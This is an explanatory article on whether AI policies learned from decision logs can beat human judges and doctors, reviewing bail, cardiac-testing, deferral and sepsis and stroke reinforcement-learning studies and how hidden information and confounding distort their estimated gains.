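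Differences in officers' skill affect the three methods differently. In contraction, the AI starts with the people the lenient officer approved. If that officer is unusually perceptive, this group is safer than one the AI could have chosen alone, so the AI's score overstates how well it would do without the officer. If the officer refuses people almost at random, the AI starts with a worse group and its score may be too low. The lender can partly check this by repeating the exercise with several lenient officers.

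Differences in skill are one reason the ordering of cases can fail when leniency is used as an instrument. A perceptive strict officer will approve some good applicants whom a careless lenient officer refuses, as in the example where the formula gave a 30% default rate for loans that defaulted 24% of the time. Extrapolation can still work if differences in skill are unrelated to leniency, because they only scatter the points around the curve. But if the most lenient judges are also the most skilled, they release people who are safer than average for that release rate. The curve is then too low at the lenient end, and extending it to 100% will probably understate the risk of releasing everyone.

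Differences in skill also affect which human decisions an AI should replace. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 study of the New York data, which makes weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes did better than leaving every decision to judges. When the algorithm replaced every decision, the result depended on how much weight the court gave to avoiding misconduct compared with keeping people out of jail.

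## Did the hidden information make human decisions better?

An interview can help a loan officer or mislead one. Of the two officers who saw the same 1,000 applicants, one earned 140 by picking out steady borrowers, and the other lost 340 by mistaking smooth talk for reliability. Replacing an officer with an AI loses useful judgment in the first case and removes a source of error in the second. Several tests are meant to show whether the person who produced a log was helped or misled by the hidden information.

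### Imitating the judges

One approach is to compare people's decisions with those of a model that predicts what they would decide without the hidden information. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, which they call the predicted judge, to predict from recorded facts alone whether New York judges would release a defendant. Its training data doesn't include who missed court, so it can't outperform the judges by learning from outcomes. The judges should make better decisions than the model if their courtroom impressions are useful, and worse ones if those impressions mostly distort their decisions.

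In the loan example, a copy of either officer sees 1,000 identical files, so it can only approve 500 at random. Of those borrowers, 350 would repay and 150 would default, for a loss of 100. The first officer does 240 better than the copy, and the second does 240 worse. The lender could not run this test because it has no outcomes for refused applicants. The researchers could run it in New York because lenient judges had released many people like those whom stricter judges jailed.

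Kleinberg and colleagues used contraction again, starting with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, but this time jailing first those the predicted judge was most likely to jail. If the predicted judge had jailed as many extra people as the next most lenient fifth of judges did, it would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%. It could have matched the judges' reduction by jailing an extra 4.7% of defendants instead of 6.6%. The predicted judge did worse than the model that predicts missed court dates, but better than the judges it imitated. The researchers conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern was noise.

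A copy can also outperform the judges because it pools the habits of many judges, and an average of many opinions is often better than a typical single one. To check this, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the real judges. But even a copy of one judge averages over that judge's good and bad days. A judge might read defendants fairly well and still do worse than the copy because fatigue or mood outweighs the benefit of those impressions. The test measures the net effect of everything missing from the file, so it can't show that each missing factor was useless.

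Judges may also have wanted something other than fewer missed court dates, such as keeping a parent at home. In reply, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment that gave eight of 16 Philadelphia judges bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, which Kleinberg and colleagues take as a sign that the judges had not already been doing what they wanted. But the judges might equally have been deferring to an official document.

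Another possibility is that judges meant to jail risky people but set bail too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the riskiest 1% of defendants released without any bail missed court 59.2% of the time, about as often as the riskiest 1% of all released defendants.

As in any contraction, lenient judges had already screened the copy's starting group, which also helped the copy. The result is therefore good evidence that stricter judges chose their extra detainees badly, but weaker evidence that a court could do without judges' impressions altogether.

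### Which patients should doctors test for a heart attack?

Medicine allows a different kind of check, because a hospital can often see what happened to the patients whom doctors did not test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors chose to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment.

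The researchers trained a model on 16,405 recorded characteristics to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They used it only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then looked at what happened to those groups.

Over-testing was easier to assess than under-testing because the log holds a result for every tested patient. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks acceptable by common standards. The figure was about $1.35 million for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests.

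The log can't show under-testing directly because it has no test results for untested patients. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have known something reassuring about the rest. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would reveal 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same set of records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible and show that the excess arises partly because doctors see electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which the main model lacked. For patients whose recordings were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk of 97.5% of patients and of all the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors used their hidden information well, so filling in the missing test results with the model's original predictions would have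 greatly exaggerated their mistakes.

The researchers therefore counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after each visit. If doctors had good private reasons for thinking these patients were safe, few of the patients should have come to harm. The highest-risk tenth of the scale contained 0.15% of untested patients, and 15.6% of that group died or had a serious heart problem. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2%.

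Many of these patients never had an electrocardiogram, which doctors normally order for anyone they suspect of a blockage, treatable or not. This suggests that their doctors missed the danger, rather than recognising it and judging the patients too frail for treatment.

The strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment, which doesn't depend on guessing what the doctors knew. Staff on some emergency shifts test more than staff on others, and patients don't choose their shift by how often its staff test. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no clear difference to health. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of about a third.

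So the same doctors had useful hidden information and also made serious errors with the information on file. They gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain and used too simple a model of risk. Cutting tests for everyone would not fix this, since doctors on low-testing shifts also tested fewer of the high-risk patients.

### Can private information excuse any pattern of decisions?

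A defender of human judgment can always suggest that a puzzling decision reflected something the person saw or a goal the analyst overlooked. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) works out when that defence fails. It is the working-paper version of the New York study that found at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes.

Suppose a judge released some defendants who had missed court before, and 40% of them missed it again. The judge also jailed some defendants with clean records, and comparison with more lenient judges suggests that at most 30% of them would have missed court. If the judge released everyone below some level of risk, the average risk would be below that level in each released group and above it in each jailed group, whatever the judge noticed in court. The cut-off would therefore have to be at least 40% and at most 30%, which is impossible.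 The judge must have misjudged how earlier missed dates relate to risk.

The argument needs two conditions. First, there must be some limit on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which in New York comes from the near-random assignment of judges. Second, the analyst must name some recorded facts that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds jailing the person. If a judge could have a separate cut-off for every kind of defendant, 40% and 30% could both be acceptable. Rambachan proves that unless both conditions hold, any set of decisions is consistent with a judge who predicts perfectly well.

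The New York analysis assumes that judges may treat defendants of different races differently but consider a history of missed court dates only as a sign of risk. That is plausible, but a judge who wants to punish past absences would violate this assumption and look mistaken. The 20% figure could also be too low, since it is a minimum and judges who pass the test may still make mistakes that it can't detect.

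Rambachan also objects to Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of an algorithm with all judges pooled together. That comparison assumes that judges share the same goals and private information. Testing one judge at a time does not require this assumption.

The judges who made detectable mistakes reacted too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. Rambachan simulated replacing their decisions only at those two extremes, and scored the result by combining the rate of missed court dates with the share of defendants in jail. The worst-case score improved by up to 20%. Replacing all of these judges' decisions could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the court gave to missed court dates and to jailing. Even judges who make detectable mistakes may therefore know something useful about the cases in between.

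The study of bail overrides by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang supports the same conclusion, because only about 10% of the judges gained accuracy by overriding the algorithm. A court that banned overrides would gain accuracy on average, but it would lose the better decisions of the few judges whose private information helped more than their errors hurt. Those few judges could not be identified from a model trained to imitate all the judges together.

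### Auditing experts for extra information

People can also be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this. It looks for evidence against the statement

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that once the recorded facts X are known, the expert's decision Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y.

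The test works by swapping decisions:

1. Pair up cases with identical records.
2. In each pair, exchange the two decisions with a probability of one half.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong.
4. Repeat many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

The shuffled decisions should do about as well as the real ones if the expert knew only what was in the file. If the real decisions nearly always do better, the expert was using information that wasn't in the file.

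The researchers applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine facts was available. The researchers counted it as right to admit patients who then needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or had to return to hospital, and to send everyone else home.

By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time. The rule caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, and the doctors caught 99%. But among 1,000 pairs with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made matters worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

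This shows that the doctors knew more than the nine facts, but perhaps not more than the full medical record contains. For example, the score does not include blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and which an AI could often find in the patient's file.

The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. Doctors can give urgent treatment only to patients who are in hospital, so admitting a patient could itself make that patient more likely to count as having needed admission. Alur and colleagues argue that this is a small problem, because a separate specialist decides on treatment and the records show who came back. The lender could not use the test, because it never learns whether a refusal was right.

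An audit becomes more useful if it identifies the cases in which to ask the expert. Matching on identical records makes this difficult, because few patients are identical. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They therefore grouped patients who look alike to a whole class of models, even if their records differ slightly. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

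|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In words, no model in the class can predict which members of the group will do badly.

For simple decision trees, seven groups were enough, and the doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within them. A hospital could ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where it improves predictions and rely on the score in the others. With a more powerful class of models, the doctors' decisions might improve predictions less.

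Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that human judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients in an X-ray classification task, even though algorithms often did better on average. The researchers could identify these patients in advance.

### Giving the AI the human's answer

When an officer's interview notes are missing, the officer's decision is still a clue to what they contained. In the loan example, the best rule that uses only the files is to refuse everyone, which earns 0, while following the officer's decisions earns 140. An AI that saw the officer's decision before making its own could follow it too.

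Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, call such a rule a super-policy. For a case with record s in which the human recommends a′, it takes the action a with the highest value of

E[R(a) | S = s, A = a′]

where R(a) is the reward that would follow from action a. The super-policy can always copy the human or ignore the human, so with perfect knowledge of these averages it can't do worse than either the human or the best AI working alone.

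| Profit from the 1,000 applicants | Officer who reads people well | Officer misled by smooth talk |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 140 | −340 |
| Copy of the officer, using files only | −100 | −100 |
| Best rule using files only | 0 | 0 |
| Super-policy | 140 | 140 |

The second officer's decisions are just as informative as the first's, but they are mostly wrong. That officer refuses 400 steady and 100 shaky applicants, so the super-policy reverses every one of the officer's decisions.

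The super-policy only ties with the first officer, who already makes those decisions as well as anyone could. It can beat both the officer and the AI only if the human's choice is informative in some cases and the human should have chosen differently in others. Suppose another 200 people apply with excellent files, 95% of whom would repay, and the officer approves half of them at random. The officer now earns 220 in total, and an AI working alone earns 160 by lending only to those 200 applicants. The super-policy follows the officer on the ordinary files, approves all the excellent ones, and earns 300.

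The rule is hard to learn because learning when to overrule a refusal requires knowing how refused applicants would have behaved, which the log doesn't record. Wang and colleagues use the proximal approach, so their guarantee depends on stand-ins for the hidden information, and nobody can fully check that these stand-ins are valid. An officer must still make a recommendation in every case, so the lender saves nothing on interviews. The rule also assumes that officers will keep deciding as they did in the log, but they may take less care or start to exaggerate once they know the AI makes the final decision.

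In simulations, the method worked best when the human's choices revealed most about the hidden information. The evidence from real patients is limited. Wang and colleagues used records of 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 British hospitals, where doctors had recommended 4,934 of them for intensive care. The estimated seven-day survival rate was 88.7% under the super-policy, and 88.2% and 88.1% under two AI policies that ignored the doctors' recommendations, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. The researchers calculated these rates with the same stand-ins they used to learn the policies, so a bad stand-in would distort both the policies and the estimates. They compared the super-policy only with other AI policies, not with the doctors.

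In a second set of intensive-care records, the super-policy brought no gain. A model could predict the clinicians' actions from the recorded facts with more than 99% accuracy, which suggests that their choices revealed little hidden information. Any organisation can run this check on its own log before investing in a super-policy. High accuracy means there is little to gain, but low accuracy could result from either useful private information or inconsistent decisions.

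*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses human choices earlier, when training the model. If people nearly always refuse a certain kind of case, the method records those cases as bad outcomes, assuming that experts who agree are probably right. The researchers tried it on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. The method made little difference there because few calls were of a kind that staff almost always dismissed. It also doesn't correct for hidden information, which matters most where people with the same file get different decisions.

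### Deciding who should decide

An organisation can send some cases to people and leave the rest to an AI. Researchers call this deferral. A routing rule determines who decides each case based on the recorded facts, and a second rule determines the action in the cases left to the AI.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) adapts this to logs with hidden information. If the log holds an outcome for every decision, the human's average result for a given kind of file can be calculated directly from the log, and it already reflects the hidden information. Only the AI's result has to be guessed, so the method scores the AI by its worst case under a cap, like Λ, on how much the hidden information influenced decisions. It sends a file to a human when the human's average result, minus the cost of the human's time, is better than the AI's worst case.

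For the lender with 1,000 identical files, the officer earns 0.14 per applicant. A method that ignored hidden information would estimate that the approve-everyone AI earns 0.28 and assign it every case. With Λ set to 4, the AI's worst case is a loss of 0.80 per applicant, so the applications stay with the officer. If the officer were the one who falls for smooth talk, the log would record a loss of 0.34 per applicant, and the method would let the AI refuse everyone. Refusing everyone would avoid the officer's losses but, unlike the super-policy, would not use the officer's mistakes.

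Gao and Yin prove that if the cap is high enough and the log is large, a combined system that beats the human in the worst case will also beat the human in reality. A more elaborate version also chooses which human gets each case, which helps when some people have better hidden information than others.

The researchers tested the method on home-equity credit files and on records from a large stroke trial, with three simulated decision-makers in each. Two used little hidden information, and the third used more. The version that chose between individual humans did best when the researchers set the caps correctly. Caps that were too high reduced the gains but did not remove them.

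These tests favour deferral, because the researchers built the simulated humans to tend to choose the better action. Another test used five real people's judgements of whether sentences were scientific, and the combined system again did best. But the researchers created the hidden-information problem in that test themselves, by deleting some of the best outcomes from one group and some of the worst from the other.

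Deferral is cheaper than a super-policy because people review only some of the cases. But the routing rule uses only the file, so it can't pick out the applicants whose interviews would be revealing, and it sends all 1,000 identical files to the same place. If interviews cost the lender more than 0.14 per applicant, the cheapest safe choice is to stop interviewing and refuse all 1,000, including the 500 steady applicants.

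## What have studies of medical treatment records shown?

Sepsis kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States. Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give these patients and when to start vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Intensive care units also record patients' condition many times a day, so researchers have often used sepsis records to test whether an AI could learn to treat patients better than doctors do.

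### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the policy with the highest total reward over a series of decisions. They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital.

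The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. At each step, they used 48 recorded facts, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 states. The AI then chose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

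The policy depended on how the researchers grouped patients into states, so they built 500 models with different groupings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling.

The doctors' decisions scored 56.9 and the AI's scored 84.5. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, these scores correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. Such a drop would be extraordinary because, according to the same paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

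The AI recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the AI's policy. Komorowski and colleagues reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations, and rose as doses went further above or below them. They called for clinical trials before anyone relied on the system.

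### Why giving no drugs scored well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original results, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 models. Few doctors would believe that withholding all drugs was better, so a fault in the model or the scoring was the likelier explanation.

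Weighted importance sampling can produce this result even when the record shows exactly how ill everyone was. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill. Doctors give them no drugs, and 4 die. The other 20 are severely ill. Doctors give all of them drugs, and 10 die. The death rate under the doctors' decisions is 14%. Because the record has no severely ill patients who went without drugs, all 20 get a weight of zero when the method evaluates a no-drug policy. The policy's estimated death rate is therefore 4 out of 80, or 5%.

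Jeter and colleagues make a similar argument about the AI Clinician. Nearly two-thirds of patients in both datasets never received a vasopressor, and a policy that differs from the doctors' in the hardest cases is not scored on those cases.

They also rebuilt the system to see what it would recommend for individual patients. They used the records of 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, divided into one-hour steps. The rebuilt AI scored well on average, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours when the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

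The AI could also have learned the wrong lesson from the original four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure may collapse and a doctor may restore it with a vasopressor. The average blood pressure for that step can then look normal, as if the doctor had given the drug to someone who didn't need it.

The rebuilt system used different patients and time steps, so it doesn't prove that the original would have neglected the same patient. The no-drug result is stronger evidence because it comes from the original paper. Komorowski and colleagues later explained their methods in more detail in a working paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

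Three of the researchers who developed the AI Clinician had already helped write a warning about such methods, the 2018 study that found only 25 matching patients out of 3,855. In that study, Gottesman and colleagues also reported that their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The records contained almost no untreated patients for comparison, so the algorithm recommended a rarely tried option over one with known bad results.

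The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers grouped the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises readers to ask whether the AI had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many patients' treatment matched the proposed policy, and whether the AI would behave as intended in real use. It concludes that records are most reliable for refining what doctors already do. This is a reasonable use of the data, but it excludes the large departures from current practice that would produce the most impressive estimates.

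### Random treatment as a test of the scoring

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, varying the policies, patient groups, rewards and estimators. To test the scoring methods, they included policies that no doctor would follow, such as giving random doses. If random doses appear to beat the doctors, the estimate is probably wrong.

The table shows results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to detect patients who are getting worse. Higher numbers in the table are better.

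| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (actual result) | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Highest dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Model trained to imitate doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

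The last four rows show reinforcement learning policies. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors and three of these four policies. Under the doubly robust estimate, every policy scored higher than the doctors, and giving everyone the highest dose ranked second among the ten policies tested.

Results varied with the reward. When the reward counted only survival, the learned policies generally did better than the deliberately simple ones. Conservative Q-learning also did well in a group of patients whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly, scoring −1.90 compared with the doctors' −3.41. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning might help some patients. But the estimator that produced this score had also favoured random doses, so the score is more useful as a reason to study those patients than as evidence of a benefit.

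### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low, with norepinephrine first and may then add a second drug, vasopressin. In a more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals.

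The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the rule decided whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

The main test used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The rule's total reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than the doctors'.

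Kalimouttou and colleagues then checked hour by hour whether the doctors had done what the rule advised. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Matching was also linked to lower odds of needing kidney support, but not of needing a ventilator.

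Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, only 14% started it in the hour the rule recommended.

The researchers ran two falsification tests, which look for effects that should not exist. In one, they tested whether matching the rule was linked to dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. In the other, they tested an arbitrary rule that started vasopressin two hours after shock began. Neither test showed a clear link, with odds ratios of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) and 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30).

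These results are only mildly reassuring. If patients whose care matched the rule were already less ill, they would die less often in both odd and even hours, so the first test would not detect this bias. The second test is more useful, because attentive hospitals might start vasopressin early under either rule. But patients who match a fixed two-hour rule may differ from those who match a rule that responds to their condition.

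Other checks weakened the finding. At the 18 hospitals of one Pennsylvania health system, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) after adjustment for differences between hospitals and units. When the researchers gave somewhat less weight to later rewards, the overall odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The link with survival was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Changing the rewards or time steps can produce a worse rule, so these results don't refute the original one, but the finding does depend on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently.

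### How much hidden information would explain the result?

The OVISS data did not include the source of the infection, the results of bacterial tests or how soon doctors controlled the source, for example by draining an abscess. Any of these could affect both treatment and survival. The researchers reported an E-value of 1.46, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and survival to explain away their result.

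Death was common among these patients, so the odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. A standard approximation takes its square root, which turns 0.81 into a risk ratio of 0.90. Patients whose care differed from the rule therefore had about 1/0.90 = 1.11 times the risk of death, and the E-value formula gives

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor could explain the result if it was 1.46 times as common among patients whose care differed from the rule and multiplied their risk of death by 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive. A delay in controlling an infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

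Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, use OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies. They add antibiotics and other vasopressors to the list of missing factors and conclude that relatively small hidden differences could have influenced the results. They also object that the study compared its rule with simple rules that start vasopressin too late, such as when lactate exceeds 4. A threshold of 2 would have been a fairer comparison.

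The reward may also explain why the rule recommends vasopressin so often. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues point out that many small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Trials show that vasopressin reduces the need for drugs like norepinephrine, so the rule could earn points by recommending it even if no more patients survived.

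Earlier randomized trials offer only weak evidence that vasopressin and similar drugs save lives. Murray and colleagues cite a combined risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and describe the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected. Part of the difference arises because the OVISS result is an odds ratio. Converted to a risk ratio, it is about 0.90, which is within the trials' range. The trials therefore don't contradict OVISS, but they are also compatible with no benefit. They tested the drugs in general rather than this rule for timing them, and some later analyses of trial data suggest that timing and patient selection matter.

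Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and they call for randomized trials before doctors use the rule. The study makes a good case for such a trial, but it is much weaker evidence that doctors should nearly triple the share of patients who get vasopressin.

### Why patients who match the rule may do better anyway

The AI Clinician and OVISS studies both reported that patients did better when their treatment matched the AI's advice. Those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is not a direct test of the advice.

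To demonstrate the problem, Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates among sepsis patients against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the researchers' AI recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero, as in the AI Clinician study. They drew the same curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never gave drugs. These were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

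The patients whose treatment matched the no-drug policy were again less ill. The other curves looked similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most dose levels were close to zero on the graph's scale, so a large gap usually meant that a very ill patient had received a large dose.

Unlike a simple curve, OVISS adjusted for recorded signs of illness, but hidden information can still make a useless rule look good. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns of a "palliative confounder" in intensive care treatment that supports blood pressure and circulation. It argues that standard measures of a model's error miss the resulting mistakes and proposes checking what the model would recommend if the clinical situation were changed.

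Decisions to stop trying to cure a patient could be such a confounder. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same record, the rule recommends vasopressin for all of them, and the drug has no effect on survival. For 50 of them, the doctors and family have agreed on comfort care, but the data don't show this. Doctors give vasopressin to 500 of the other 950, chosen at random.

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
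| Received vasopressin, as the rule advised | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Did not receive it, full treatment | 450 | 180 (40%) |
| Did not receive it, comfort care | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| All who did not receive it | 500 | 225 (45%) |

The odds of death are 200 to 300 among patients who matched the rule and 225 to 275 among those who did not. The odds ratio is 0.81, the same as in OVISS, even though the drug did nothing. Adjusting for what is in the records can't correct this, as in the lender example, where the files were identical.

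This example doesn't show that comfort care explains the OVISS result, but the patient characteristics the study describes don't include decisions to limit treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could save lives whichever drug the patient receives. The data would instead understate vasopressin's benefit if doctors gave it mainly to patients who looked sicker than their records indicated.

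### A stroke study in which the gain disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, from August 2026, found a different source of error in the reward. It used records of stroke patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients and tested whether an AI could improve the choice of drugs that prevent blood clots, sometimes combined with a statin. The AI chose among six treatments, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

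The reward came mainly from patients' disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Under fitted Q-evaluation, the AI had a small but statistically significant advantage over the doctors. The advantage grew when the reward also included a penalty for patients whose condition worsened within 72 hours.

A patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. The study therefore trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment, then rewarded the AI only when the patient did better than predicted. The study made the same correction for early worsening.

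| Reward | AI's estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome, compared with prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both, compared with prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, compared with prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

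The one-year figures cover 35,744 patients. Even the uncorrected gains were tiny. The study counts one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in the units of the reward, as the smallest change that is important to patients. A gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of that.

Differences in stroke severity can look like a treatment effect. Suppose half of all patients have mild strokes and half have severe ones. Whichever of two drugs they take, patients with mild strokes end up with a disability score of 1 and those with severe strokes end up with a score of 4. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. Patients on drug A then average 1.6, and those on drug B average 3.4.

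If the value model does not fully separate mild strokes from severe ones, it will attribute part of the difference in their outcomes to drug A. A policy of giving everyone drug A will then seem better than the doctors' choices. If the reward is instead the difference between each patient's outcome and the outcome predicted from their severity, every patient scores zero and the false advantage disappears.

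The study calls this reward-embedded confounding. Stroke severity was in the record, unlike the officer's impressions in the loan example, but the estimator had still not fully accounted for it. A perfect estimator would give a fixed policy the same gain under both rewards, because a patient's predicted outcome on arrival does not depend on who chooses the treatment. The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate counted differences in severity as a treatment effect. Changing the reward may also have changed the policy the AI learned, so the two estimates may not describe exactly the same decisions.

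The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which looks far more secure than the 1.46 in OVISS. The study concludes that E-values cannot detect confounding in the reward. But the two numbers are not comparable, because the stroke study calculated its E-value in an unusual way. It divided the gain by its standard error and converted the result into a risk ratio:

risk ratio = exp(gain / standard error)

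This makes the E-value depend on the estimate's precision. Halving the standard error would raise the E-value from 18 to nearly 180 with no increase in the gain. A value of 18.37 therefore doesn't mean that only a very strong hidden factor could explain such a tiny gain. The study describes its E-values as approximate and the conversion as non-standard.

Two further analyses supported the conclusion that the AI had little or no advantage. One estimated treatment effects without reinforcement learning, and most of the apparent benefit also disappeared after the correction. The other compared treatments directly and showed no clear difference in how often patients had another ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel.

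The correction might also have removed some real benefit, at most 27% by the study's estimate. Restoring that much would raise the corrected gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still far below an important change. Doctors at these hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The evidence comes from one registry, and the study's only author, Kihun Rhee, works for the company JLK Inc. The same error could affect other studies that use patients' outcomes as rewards, but researchers still need to test how common it is.

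### What sepsis studies claim now

Researchers continued to claim large gains over doctors after the early criticism of the AI Clinician. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a 2024 sepsis study that reported an improvement of 10 percentage points and a 2025 heart disease study that reported 32%. Neither these studies nor the AI Clinician paper reported results from fitted Q-evaluation. In the stroke data, estimating the AI's value directly from its own learned predictions gave results 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

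Some recent work makes narrower claims. In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from eight hospitals to simulate how a sepsis patient would respond to different treatments. Their system uses these simulations to choose the treatment with the best predicted result. They still use importance sampling, but they mainly compare their system with other reinforcement learning methods, not with doctors. It did about as well as those methods under importance sampling and better in simulation.

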